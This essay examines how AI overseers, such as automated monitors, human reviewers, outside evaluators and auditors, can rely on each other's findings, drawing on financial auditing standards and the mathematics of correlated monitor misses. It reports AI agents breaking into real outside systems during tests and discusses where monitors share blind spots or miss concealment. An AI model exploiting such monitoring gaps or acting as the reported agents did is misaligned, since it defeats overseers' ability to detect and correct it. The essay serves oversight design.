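# When One AI Overseer May Rely on Another Overseer's Findings

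## What it means for one overseer to rely on another

AI oversight means checking how AI systems behave and whether the companies that build them keep them within safe limits. It usually happens in layers. At a large developer, a program scans the activity of the company's AI systems, and employees read whatever it flags as suspicious. Another team tests new models and writes up the risks. An outside organisation may review the write-up, and regulators, customers and the public read the result. Hardly anyone in this chain sees everything the previous layer saw, so each has to decide how far to trust someone else's work. Six large companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so more outsiders will soon face that decision.

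An overseer, or layer, is any person, program or organisation that checks an AI system or another overseer's work, such as a program that reads transcripts or a government ministry. A finding is an overseer's statement about the system, together with whatever work supports it. The statement can easily reach a reader without the work, as when the reader hears only that a model passed. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that "safer than its predecessor" means that a model scored better on a set of tests someone built, and that the claim is no sounder than those tests. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI wants reports to specify which claim a test was meant to examine and what evidence there is that the result is valid.

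Reliance means using another overseer's finding as a reason for one's own conclusion without repeating all the work behind it. Someone who disputes half the arguments in a risk report but accepts its test scores without checking them is still relying on the scores. The term is not a criticism, because reliance can be sound.

### An example: 100,000 records

Suppose a company runs AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents leave 100,000 records of their work, and in 100 of those records the agent committed a serious violation, such as breaking into a computer system. An automated monitor scans all the records and flags some, and a human reviewer reads each flagged record and confirms or dismisses it. The company finds few confirmed cases and concludes that serious violations are rare. An outside evaluator must then decide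 whether to accept that conclusion.

The company knows only how many violations it confirmed, and nobody in the story knows the figure of 100. A low count could mean either that there were few violations or that the monitor is bad at spotting them.

A check can raise a false alarm, by flagging a record that contains no violation, or miss, by passing a record that contains one. Its miss rate is the share of violations it fails to report. The human reviewer sees every false alarm and can dismiss it, but never sees a missed violation. So the company can estimate from its own files how often the monitor raises false alarms, but the miss rate depends on violations in records that no human read. Much of the difficulty in relying on another overseer comes from this difference.

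Something close to the example happened in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude models had got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company found three and disclosed them on July 30. In August, its staff found another set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. The company had missed this incident mainly because the original search didn't include those transcripts.

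Anthropic then ran a much broader scan of roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The scan found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, but there were only four incidents, and all of them arose in tests that a single evaluation partner had built, so finding them again is weak evidence that the scan would catch an incident of a different kind.

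Overseers further along had to decide how to interpret the original count. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, which could not read the transcripts, rightly asked Anthropic in a follow-up letter which time period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

### Accept, reperform or test afresh

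The evaluator in the example can simply accept the company's finding as a representation, which is a statement that the assessed party makes and the assessor does not test. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes one such representation. OpenAI said that it had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards, and that its own testers had confirmed the final version blocked every verified high-severity "jailbreak" (a way of getting a model past its safeguards) for cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test that final version, so outsiders had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

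An overseer can accept a company's facts and still dispute the conclusions drawn from them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks. They based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who rely only on a company's report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't discover that a number in it is wrong unless the report contradicts itself.

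A second option is to reperform part of the work by repeating some of the company's tests and checking whether the results match. The term comes from auditing, where PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard from the board that oversees auditors of US-listed companies, defines reperformance as independently carrying out procedures that company staff originally performed. The evaluator might take a batch of records, run the company's monitor over them again, reread the flagged ones and compare the results with the company's. This would expose careless counting, a reviewer who cleared cases without properly checking them, or a monitor that had never been switched on. It would do very little to expose violations that the monitor cannot recognise, because the monitor will tend to miss them again.

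To find those, the evaluator has to run its own test, choosing its own records and reading them in its own way. The choice of records matters as much as the reading. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor who examines items because they look suspicious may not project the results onto the whole population, while an auditor who draws a sample does so to learn about the whole. By the same rule, the company's reviewer, who reads only flagged records, can't project the results onto all the records. An evaluator could do so if it drew records at random, including ones the monitor had passed.

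The word "assessment" often obscures the differences between these options. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety, but confirming a result differs from adding evidence to it. Real engagements often combine both with accepting some claims unchecked. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it started its own suite of software tasks on the model and also received the company's updated answers to a questionnaire. Even an evaluator who runs new tests relies on the company's representations. Someone who samples from the 100,000 records is trusting that the company handed over all of them, and Anthropic's first scan went wrong on this point, apparently unintentionally.

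### In sequence, side by side, and one above the other

How much a second check adds depends partly on where it comes in the process. Checks run in sequence when the second covers only what the first flags. For example, a bank's software flags unusual card payments, and a clerk reviews only those. The monitor and the human reviewer work the same way. The reviewer can correct the monitor's false alarms and can also wrongly dismiss a real problem, but cannot catch anything the monitor didn't flag.

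Two checks run in parallel when each covers the same cases separately, as when two teachers mark the same exam papers without seeing each other's marks. The second teacher can then catch what the first overlooked. This separation is easy to lose. In 2025, an internal Anthropic team and METR both reviewed the company's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and METR lists the internal team's draft review among the materials it received. The draft may well have helped METR by pointing to weak spots it would otherwise have had to find. But because METR had the draft, any agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than agreement between reviewers who worked separately.

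A check on the checker tests how well the checker does its job. A head examiner, for instance, re-marks a handful of papers to learn how well the teacher marks, and the pupils' grades are incidental. In the running example, the evaluator could plant a known violation (a "seeded fault") among the records and see whether the monitor flags it. Institutions can also play this role. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Another body could check that one, and so on, but the chain has to stop somewhere, so people have to rely on the last body without anyone having checked it.

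### Two senses of "independent"

A check can be independent in two senses. It is organisationally independent if it is free from the control, money and interests of the party it examines. Two checks are statistically independent if, when one misses a problem in a case, the other is no more likely to miss it too. Otherwise the checks have correlated errors, which fall on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

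A checker can be independent of the company and still make the same mistakes. For example, a university laboratory that takes no money from the company and owes it nothing might scan the 100,000 records with a monitor built on the same language model as the company's and given much the same instructions. If both monitors overlook the same well-disguised break-ins, the laboratory will honestly report that violations are rare, but its agreement with the company will be much weaker evidence than it appears to be.

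The reverse is also possible. Two employees of the company examine the agents' work, one by reading transcripts and the other by reading network traffic logs. An intrusion that looks innocent in the transcript may be obvious in the logs, so the two employees' errors might be largely unrelated. But they answer to the same manager, who can withhold both findings.

Statistical independence therefore mostly affects what the checks find between them, while organisational independence mostly affects whether the findings are reported. METR has been unusually open about the limits on its organisational independence. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to internal models and non-public information. The companies could not veto the public report, but they could redact information about themselves, or leave the exercise silently at any point before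 approving what METR could disclose. METR also says that in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Readers can therefore infer less from the absence of bad news in the report, though none of this would make METR's tests worse at detecting faults.

Remedies for one kind of dependence may not fix the other. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to observe cooling-off periods when they move between industry and audit jobs, but neither measure would stop an auditor from repeating the company's blind spots. They also want auditors to define their own metrics instead of validating metrics the company has chosen, which would partly address that problem.

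Better access can also reduce an evaluator's organisational independence. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards calling this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Her worry is plausible, but an evaluator who stays outside and sees less will have to take more of the company's statements on trust.

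### Why neither blanket rule works

Testing everything again at every layer would take too much work. Even Anthropic, with its own files and its own models, used a crude first filter on its 481 million transcripts. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is no more useful than giving them none, because "they can't get anything done". He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team.

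Confidentiality is another obstacle. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many safety and security details private. They propose four assurance levels, which are degrees of confidence in an audit's conclusion based on the auditor's access and testing. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and only at the highest could they rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest level and say the top two are not yet feasible. Any AI audit possible today therefore relies to some extent on the company.

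Time is another reason to rely on another overseer's findings. An accurate audit conclusion may, they warn, become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, so an evaluator who insisted on redoing everything could finish after the system had changed too much for the verdict to apply.

Accepting every finding unchecked works no better. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a "no". METR also thought the survey was weak evidence, partly because the sample was so small. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own evaluations. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. An overseer that accepted the whole report would have reached the right answer on inadequate grounds, and would have had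 no warning when such grounds later led to a wrong answer.

Sometimes the check behind a finding was not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the company's disclosure that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Anthropic had relied on outside vendors to vet them, and many of those vendors lacked adequate screening. Reperforming even a few of the checks might have revealed either problem.

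A later layer of oversight needs a way to tell which findings it can accept and which it should probe. External auditors of company accounts have rules for this. IIA Nederland, the Dutch institute of internal auditors, notes that they must reperform some of the internal auditors' work when they use it. Such rules show what an experienced profession requires, though a rule can be sensible without anyone having measured how many errors it prevents. Probability theory lets us calculate how many faults will get past a set of checks, but only if we know the checks' miss rates and how much their errors overlap. Experiments can measure these for particular checkers on particular tasks, and can also test whether a second reviewer becomes less careful after seeing a first reviewer's answer. Long-running systems outside AI show how chains of checks hold up under real workloads and pressure, but it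 is hard to isolate the causes of their results. The record of outside evaluators at AI companies in 2025 and 2026 is the most directly relevant evidence, but it is short, the companies shaped many of the terms, and it contains no count of the faults that every layer missed.

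## What auditing rules require before another's work is used

Financial auditors rarely have to check everything themselves. A large company usually has internal auditors, another firm may have audited its foreign subsidiaries, and its payroll provider may have hired an auditor to examine the payroll system. Auditing has separate rules for each case, and accountants have been writing rules about relying on others' work for more than fifty years. These rules weren't written for AI, but an evaluator deciding how much to rely on an AI company's low count of violations faces much the same problem.

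### Using a company's internal auditors

Internal auditors are employees who check their own company's records and procedures. The main international rules on using their work are in *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013), from the IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards. External auditors never have to use internal auditors' work. Before they do, they must judge whether the internal auditors are objective and competent, and whether they work in a systematic and disciplined way, with quality control.

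Internal auditors are objective if they don't let bias, conflicts of interest or pressure from other people override their professional judgement. The external auditor can't observe this directly, so the standard requires them to look at how the company is organised. The external auditor checks whether the internal auditors report to the board or to the managers whose work they audit, who decides their pay, whether they have other duties in the business, and whether management can restrict what they tell the external auditor. Reporting to management counts as a significant threat to objectivity, although safeguards can reduce it to an acceptable level.

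The external auditor judges the internal audit department's competence by its training, its knowledge of the company's financial reporting, and whether it has enough resources for a company of that size. A systematic approach means documented procedures, supervision and review of the work.

The external auditor may not use the work at all if the internal audit department fails any one of the tests. Objectivity and competence are matters of degree, but strength in one can't make up for a serious lack of the other. For example, the auditor may not use the work of a highly skilled department that is afraid to contradict the finance director.

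Many in-house checks don't qualify as internal audit. A warehouse manager's monthly recount of the stock is useful, but it isn't internal audit because he also runs the warehouse. The external auditor has to treat the recount as an internal control and find out whether it works before relying on it.

Even if the internal auditors pass, the external auditor must do more of the work directly when a task involves more judgement or a serious misstatement is more likely. In an example from IAASB, internal auditors working under the external auditor's supervision may check how long each invoice has been unpaid, but they shouldn't decide whether the company has set aside enough money for bad debts. Where the external auditor has identified a significant risk, they can use internal auditors' work only for procedures that need limited judgement. They must also consider whether they are still doing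 enough of the audit themselves overall.

Finally, the external auditor must test the work they plan to use, which includes reperforming some of it. Interviewing the internal auditors, observing them and reading their working papers all help, but the IAASB regards reperformance as more persuasive. The auditor needn't reperform work in every area and will usually concentrate on those that involve the most judgement and risk. They can re-examine the same items or, if that isn't possible, examine enough similar ones. The standard sets no minimum sample, so two auditors could both comply while repeating very different amounts of work.

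The external auditor remains solely responsible for the audit opinion, however much of the internal auditors' work they use. The rules have also been stable. The 2023 compilation of XRB's *ISA (NZ) 610 (Revised 2013)* (2013), the New Zealand version, includes several rounds of amendments and still has the same tests and the same duty to reperform.

### Applying the tests to an automated monitor

In the running example, if the team that builds the agents also runs the monitor, then the monitor and the human reviewer resemble the warehouse manager, not an internal audit department. The evaluator should treat them as a control of unknown quality and test it. This is probably the most useful idea an AI evaluator can take from ISA 610, because a tidy report with a low number in it is easy to mistake for a finding.

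Suppose instead that a separate safety team tests the monitor and reports to the board. The evaluator could then apply the auditing tests to that team. To judge its objectivity, they would ask who sets the threshold at which the monitor raises an alert and who can change it. If a product manager can raise the threshold to spare reviewers work in a busy week, that's a problem even if the monitor is excellent. To judge its competence, they would ask whether anyone on the team can recognise a network intrusion and whether the team has ever measured the monitor's miss rate. A systematic team would log which records the monitor scanned, keep old versions of its instructions, and have a second person check some of the cases the reviewer dismissed.

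The judgement required and the risk vary a lot within the same set of records. Whether an agent contacted an outside address is close to a matter of fact, so the evaluator could accept the company's count after some spot checks. It is much harder to decide whether the agent should have realised that it was breaking into a real system. Serious break-ins are also what the evaluator most wants to know about, so by the logic of ISA 610 the evaluator should read many of those records directly.

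An auditor who reperforms a stock count checks the shelf independently, but an evaluator who reruns the company's monitor gets no independent reading of the records. The evaluator therefore also needs their own test that includes records the monitor passed.

Under ISA 610, an audit firm faces a self-review threat if it provides internal audit services to a client and then uses the results in its own audit of that client, because it may not examine its colleagues' work sceptically enough. An evaluator who helped the company design its monitor would face the same threat.

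An external auditor may also direct a client's internal auditors to carry out audit procedures if the client agrees in writing not to interfere. However, those internal auditors may not plan the unannounced tests. AI evaluators often need company engineers to run procedures on systems the evaluators can't access. By the same rule, the engineers could run the evaluator's scripts but shouldn't know which records contain seeded faults.

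### When another audit firm did the work

A multinational company's auditor often depends on other firms abroad. In 2021, other firms took part in about 26% of audits of companies under US rules and about 68% of audits of Fortune 500 companies. One audit involved 63 other firms. These figures come from the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2022), which sets out the PCAOB's current approach and the reasons for it. The lead auditor, which is the firm that signs the audit report, now has two options.

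The lead auditor can supervise the other firm and take responsibility for its work. It tells the other firm what to cover, where the risks lie and how large an error would be tolerable. It reviews the procedures the other firm plans to use, and afterwards obtains a written statement of whether the firm followed instructions. It then decides whether it needs more evidence. Under PCAOB's *AS 2101*, the lead auditor's involvement should be in proportion to the risk in that part of the business. The lead auditor also collects written statements about the other firm's independence and skill, and must investigate anything it learns that contradicts a statement about independence. So these rules let an auditor accept some statements, but not when evidence contradicts them.

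Alternatively, PCAOB's *AS 1206* allows the lead auditor to divide responsibility with the other firm and disclose this in its report. The lead auditor names the other firm and states how much of the company it audited, for instance as a percentage of assets. In the model wording, the lead auditor's opinion on the subsidiary's figures is "based solely on the report of Firm ABC". The other firm must state in writing that it is independent and licensed and that it followed PCAOB standards, and the lead auditor must establish that the other firm knows the relevant rules. The lead auditor must also ensure that someone tests how the subsidiary's accounts were combined with the rest, since errors can arise there even if both sets of accounts are correct.

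If the lead auditor has doubts about the other firm, it must audit that firm's part itself, qualify or withhold its opinion, or withdraw. An auditor ordinarily isn't doing enough of the work to sign as lead if firms it doesn't supervise audit more than half of the company's assets or revenues. Lead auditors rarely divide responsibility with another firm, and there were 36 such cases in 2021.

An AI evaluator could use either approach with a university laboratory that tests the monitor. It could direct the laboratory and answer for the result, or refer readers to the laboratory's own report. The AI company can't take the laboratory's place in the second arrangement, because AS 1206 depends on the other firm being independent of the company under audit. But the evaluator could still make the same kind of disclosure about the company's work. It could state that it did not test the monitor, that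 its view of the violation rate rests solely on the company's count, and that this count covers all 100,000 records. Readers would then know how much of the conclusion depends on the count. ISA 610 requires less disclosure, since the external auditor must explain the planned use of internal auditors' work to the client's board but not to the public.

### What changed in 2022

Until recently, an older standard, AS 1205, gave US lead auditors a third option. They could take responsibility for another firm's work without supervising it closely. They had to ask about the other firm's reputation and independence and collect certain documents, such as a list of significant risks and how the firm had responded to them. They also had to consider visiting the firm or reviewing its audit programme, but they didn't have to do either. In June 2022, six years after first proposing changes, the PCAOB abolished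 this option for audits of financial years ending on or after December 15, 2024.

According to the SEC notice, some lead auditors had signed reports after doing little or no auditing themselves. In some cases, the partner in charge couldn't speak, read or write the language of the foreign staff they were supposed to supervise. In a 2018 case, the other auditors misrepresented their work to the lead auditor. Over about a decade, PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in roughly 25 to 45 percent of other firms' work that they selected for review.

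That range is alarming, but a serious deficiency meant that the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion, and the accounts may still have been right. Inspectors also chose audits partly because those audits looked risky, so the rate for all such work could well be lower.

Inspectors sometimes found poor work by other firms that the lead auditor had missed despite following AS 1205. Better compliance would not have helped in those cases, because the required steps were too weak.

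The PCAOB attributes much of the problem to incentives. Investors can't see how carefully a lead auditor supervises other firms, and supervision costs money, so the lead auditor has little reason to do it well. The lead auditor may also be unable to see how hard the other firm is working. AI evaluation has the same weakness, because someone reading an evaluator's report can't easily tell whether the evaluator pressed the company for its raw data or accepted the first answer it got.

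Outside the US, the corresponding standard is ISA 600, which covers audits of groups of companies. The IAASB developed it after several frauds at multinational groups audited by more than one firm, including the Italian dairy company Parmalat. The board approved a revision in December 2021, after audit regulators repeatedly reported deficiencies in group audits.

### Reports on outside service providers

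A payroll provider may have hundreds of clients, and every client's auditor wants to know whether the payroll figures are reliable. They can't all inspect the provider, so it hires one auditor, whose report goes to all of them. In the US, such a report is called a SOC 1 report when it covers controls that affect clients' accounts. ISA 402 contains the international rules for auditors who use these reports, and the PCAOB's AS 2601 is the US counterpart.

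These reports come in two types. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, such as six months. FRC's *ISA (UK) 402*, the British version of the standard, therefore treats type 2 reports as possible evidence that a provider's controls are working.

Suppose the AI company buys its monitor from an outside vendor. A type 1 report might show that, on June 1, the monitor's instructions covered break-ins and its alerts went to a trained reviewer. If someone switched the monitor off on June 2, the report would still be accurate. A type 2 report covering January to June should show whether the monitor ran throughout and whether anyone dealt with the alerts.

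Even a type 2 report may not show a monitor's miss rate, because the monitor can run every day exactly as described and still overlook half the violations. So the evaluator needs to know what the vendor's auditor tested. Under PCAOB's auditing interpretation 18 (*AI 18*), the report should list the controls, what they were meant to achieve, the tests and the results, in enough detail for other auditors to judge how useful the tests are to them. An AI evaluator should want to see how many seeded faults the vendor's auditor used, what kinds they were and how many the monitor caught.

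A report on a provider may leave out the provider's own suppliers, which accountants call a carve-out. If the monitor runs on another company's language model, a report with a carve-out would cover the vendor's instructions and alerts but not the model that reads the records. The model's developer could replace it with a new version without changing anything the vendor's auditor had checked.

The provider's controls may also depend on controls that the client has to run. Open Exam Prep's *22.3 Service Organizations, SOC Reports, and CUECs*, a study guide for accountants, gives the example of a payroll processor that may calculate pay accurately only if the client approves changes to its employee records and reviews the payroll. Center for Audit Quality (2017) advises auditors to ask which controls the client has to run and whether they are working. A monitor's vendor likewise assumes that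 the client sends it all the records and that someone reads the alerts. Anthropic's first search missed its fourth incident because it did not have all the records.

The study guide also warns that if a report covers the period to September and the client's financial year ends in December, a letter from the provider saying nothing has changed is generally not enough to cover the gap. An evaluator in November who has a monitoring report from June has a similar gap to cover.

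### Where the comparison with auditing breaks down

Much of this advice rests on reasons that aren't specific to accounting and apply equally well to AI. People responsible for a conclusion should find out how good the underlying work was, do more of the checking themselves where a mistake would be serious, and disclose what they didn't check.

The objectivity test transfers less well because it checks for pressure on people, and a monitor has no salary, career or manager to worry about. Its bias would come from its training data, instructions and alert threshold, which an organisation chart wouldn't reveal. The evaluator can still ask whether the people who control the monitor are free to let it find problems. But to detect bias in the monitor itself, they have to examine what it flags, for instance by checking whether it flags the same behaviour less often in agents built on the company's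 newest model.

Competence is easier to judge in an AI monitor than in a person. External auditors consider internal auditors' qualifications and resources partly because giving them thousands of test cases would be impractical. An evaluator can run a copy of a monitor on thousands of cases with planted faults and measure how often it misses them. AI evaluators should therefore ask for more evidence than financial auditors do, and should normally expect a measured miss rate. That rate applies only to the version and instructions tested, and to faults like the planted ones. The evaluator also has to confirm that the company uses the same monitor they tested.

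The drawback of copying is that twenty copies of one monitor, unlike twenty internal auditors, share the same blind spots.

The most serious difference is that the company under audit may have made the monitor. ISA 610 already allows for a checker on the company's payroll, since internal auditors are employees. But with a monitor built on its own model, a company can come close to writing the checker's beliefs and changing them overnight, which it doesn't do with its internal auditors. Sometimes the same model may be both the agent and the monitor, which is close to letting an employee check their own work.

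### Four levels of assurance for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues tried to design rules for AI companies directly. The table describes what an audit would involve at each of their four AI Assurance Levels. A "safety case" is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor repeats or checks | What could stay hidden |
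|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited (typically a few weeks, one system) | Most of what the company states, including how it trained the model | Runs its own tests on the model, reads documents and interviews key staff, but does not repeat the company's tests | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate (months) | That unsampled areas resemble sampled ones, and that the company is not actively deceiving it | Repeats a sample of the company's evaluations, verifies most or all of the safety case, and checks that the model it tested is the one in use | Problems in unsampled areas, secret training runs, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
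| 3, high (several years) | That the monitoring tools work, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Verifies every important part of the safety case, follows major decisions as they happen, and monitors systems continuously | Deception that involves tampered monitoring tools or collusion between several parties, compromised hardware supplies |
| 4, very high (continuous) | As little as possible, on the assumption that a well-funded company may be trying to cheat | Several teams with no shared dependencies verify claims separately, inspect sites without warning, and test hardware and tamper-evident logs | Completely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

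In the running example, a level 1 auditor would mostly have to accept the company's count of violations. A level 2 auditor would repeat some of the company's work and interview the reviewer, but would probably not find out if the company had secretly kept 10,000 records out of the system. A level 3 auditor would have a good chance of noticing, because it could examine any system and would see new agents as the company deployed them. Level 4 is for cases where level 3 isn't enough, such as verifying an agreement between the US and China.

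Auditors begin repeating the company's own tests only at level 2. Under ISA 610, a level 1 auditor couldn't use the company's internal test results as audit evidence, because it hasn't reperformed any of them. Brundage and colleagues accept that some professions wouldn't call a level 1 engagement an audit, but they still think it is better than a company's self-assessment. This seems right, since the auditor's own tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on the company's claims. METR's reviews of company risk reports are roughly at level 1.

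Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 engagement $1 million or more, while the top levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small amounts for a leading AI company, so cost is a poor excuse for staying at level 1. The top two levels, however, aren't yet feasible at any price.

A company may also refuse to give auditors the access they need. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should then draw unfavourable conclusions unless the company has a good reason for refusing. This is stricter than noting the refusal in a list of limitations, and it would reduce the incentive to withhold bad news.

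The authors list what they expect each level to detect, but they report no trial in which a level 2 audit found more faults than a level 1 audit of the same company. Several of them also work for organisations that carry out AI evaluations, so they have an interest in more evaluations being done. This doesn't make the scheme wrong, and its main virtue is that auditors would have to tell readers how much they had taken on trust, which readers can't learn from the phrase "independently assessed".

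### When a correct finding misleads

An audit can be right about everything it examined and still give the wrong impression of the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, an auditor may examine the well-behaved public product but not a riskier internal model. In the running example, this would happen if the 100,000 records came only from customers' agents and left out internal agents with wider permissions. Parts that are safe separately may also be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window becomes part of an agent that chains many steps. And a company may protect its public service well but leave the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) exposed to thieves, who could then run the model without safeguards.

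Configuration drift is the form that matters most for reliance. An AI system's behavior depends on the model, but also on the instructions the company gives it, the tools it can use, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the rules that decide which model handles which request. Companies can change everything else on this list without changing the model. Adding one tool or relaxing one filter may be enough to make an earlier finding irrelevant.

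Suppose an evaluator seeds 200 faults among the records in March and the monitor catches 180 of them. In April, the company raises the alert threshold because the reviewers have too much to read. The 90% detection rate applies only to the old threshold, so anyone who relies on the March report in May will be misled, although the evaluator made no mistake and the company may have meant no harm. A related error can arise without a later change if the evaluator tested a trial set-up that never matched the one customers were using.

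Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with its conditions, such as the model version and safety settings, and a list of changes that would require a new review. When one of those changes happens, the certificate should automatically lapse or drop to a lower level. Slow-moving matters such as governance might need a review once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents would trigger separate reviews, and software would monitor the settings that change most often.

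Findings in financial audits can also go out of date. The model report in PCAOB's AS 1206 warns that projecting a finding about controls into the future is risky, because the controls may become inadequate as conditions change. But a company's profit for 2025 won't change next year, whereas people mostly want AI safety findings to predict what a system will do next, so an expiry rule matters more for AI than for accounts.

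Such a rule will be hard to apply. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on which changes are big enough to count. If every small adjustment cancelled a finding, no finding would last a week, and companies and auditors would soon start ignoring the rule. A rule that counted only new models would miss the April change to the threshold. Unless the auditor has its own monitoring, it will also depend on the company to report changes, and so will again be relying on a representation.

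### Do the rules reduce error?

Regulators often write auditing rules after something has gone wrong, as with ISA 600 and the PCAOB's 2022 amendments, so the rules are a good guide to the shortcuts auditors take when nobody stops them. This doesn't show that auditors who follow the rules miss fewer errors. The PCAOB's economic analysis of the amendments was largely qualitative because there was little data to estimate their effects. One commenter on the proposals pointed out that some causes of poor audits are hard to isolate, and that auditors and the PCAOB can't remedy all of them.

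In 2011, 2012 and 2013, inspectors found significant deficiencies in about 32, 38 and 42 percent of the work they examined by foreign members of the six largest audit networks. The rate fell in 2014 and then stayed below its 2013 level. Some large firms had begun to supervise other auditors more closely, and the PCAOB thinks this may have contributed, which is plausible. But the evidence is limited because inspectors didn't choose the audits at random, and firms that know what inspectors look for can improve their paperwork faster than their auditing.

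The SEC notice also quotes a 2022 study of multinational group audits by Elizabeth Carson, Roger Simnett, Ulrike Thürheimer and Ann Vanstraelen. They found that involving other auditors improves audit quality as long as the main auditor does a substantial amount of the work, and that quality declines once the others' involvement passes a certain level. This supports requiring a lead auditor to do enough of the audit itself. It gives weaker support to any particular threshold, or to the tests in ISA 610, which concern internal auditors. Companies with complicated foreign operations may also both need more outside auditors and be harder to audit, so reliance may not explain all of the decline. The PCAOB reads the research as showing that using other auditors can have a positive or negative effect, depending on the audit.

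A much simpler rule is to require lead auditors to sign their findings. Brundage and colleagues cite research in which this requirement improved results in financial audits. AI evaluators could adopt it at almost no cost.

Studies of this kind have to judge audit quality indirectly, because nobody knows how many misstatements went undetected. AI evaluators could measure what their rules achieve by planting known violations among 100,000 agent records, which is fairly easy, and counting how many are found. Financial auditors mostly can't do this, because planting false invoices in a client's books would cause problems.

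## The mathematics of chained checks

External auditors have to repeat some of the internal auditors' work before they use it, but ISA 610 doesn't state how many errors the repetition should catch. We can calculate a number using probability theory if we know how often each check misses real faults and how often they miss the same ones.

In the running example, 100 of the 100,000 records contain a serious violation. Suppose the company's monitor misses 20% of violations, so 20 get past it. A university laboratory then scans all 100,000 records with its own monitor, which also misses 20% of violations. If the two monitors' errors are statistically independent, the laboratory's monitor misses 20% of the 20 violations the company missed, so 4 go undetected by both.

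To see what happens without independence, pick one of the 100 violations at random. Let A be 1 if the company's monitor misses it and 0 if not, and let B be the same for the laboratory's monitor. The product of A and B is 1 only when both monitors miss, so the average of that product is the joint miss rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Writing a and b for the two miss rates,

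joint miss rate = a × b + covariance of A and B

Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of A and B gives their correlation, ρ, which can't go above 1 or below −1. The standard deviation of a quantity that is 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise is √(a(1 − a)), so

joint miss rate = a × b + ρ × √(a(1 − a)) × √(b(1 − b))

With two 20% miss rates, both standard deviations are 0.4. A correlation of 0.4 therefore adds 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064, to the 0.04 probability that both monitors miss a violation under independence. Of every 100 violations, 10.4 escape on average instead of 4. The laboratory's monitor still catches 80% of all violations, but it misses 52% of the ones that the company's monitor missed.

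| Correlation between the monitors' misses | Violations that both miss, out of 100 | Violations that only the laboratory's monitor finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| 0.9 | 18.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

When the miss rates are equal, the number of extra finds falls in proportion to the correlation, so with a correlation of 0.4 the laboratory's scan yields 40% fewer extra finds than it would with no correlation. If the laboratory re-tests with a newer version of the company's monitor, or with the same language model and slightly different instructions, the correlation may well be as high as those near the bottom of the table.

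A monitor with a higher miss rate can be the better choice if its misses are less correlated with the other monitor's. If the laboratory's monitor had a miss rate of only 10% but kept the 0.4 correlation, 6.8 violations would escape both monitors. With a 30% miss rate and no correlation, 6 would escape both.

All this applies to checks in parallel. The company's human reviewer works in sequence, after the monitor, so the reviewer's misses add to the monitor's. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses 8 of the 80 violations that the monitor caught, 28 escape in total.

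### Why independent teams make the same mistakes

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed how teams that never talk to each other can still make correlated errors. Engineers hoped to make critical software, such as flight controls, more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the programs' outputs by vote. The usual calculation treated the programs' failures as independent, as engineers did with hardware parts that wear out.

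Eckhardt and Lee gave each input a difficulty, θ, which is the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. If we pick two programmers at random, both of their programs fail on that input with probability θ². Across all inputs, the rate of joint failure is the average of θ², and

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

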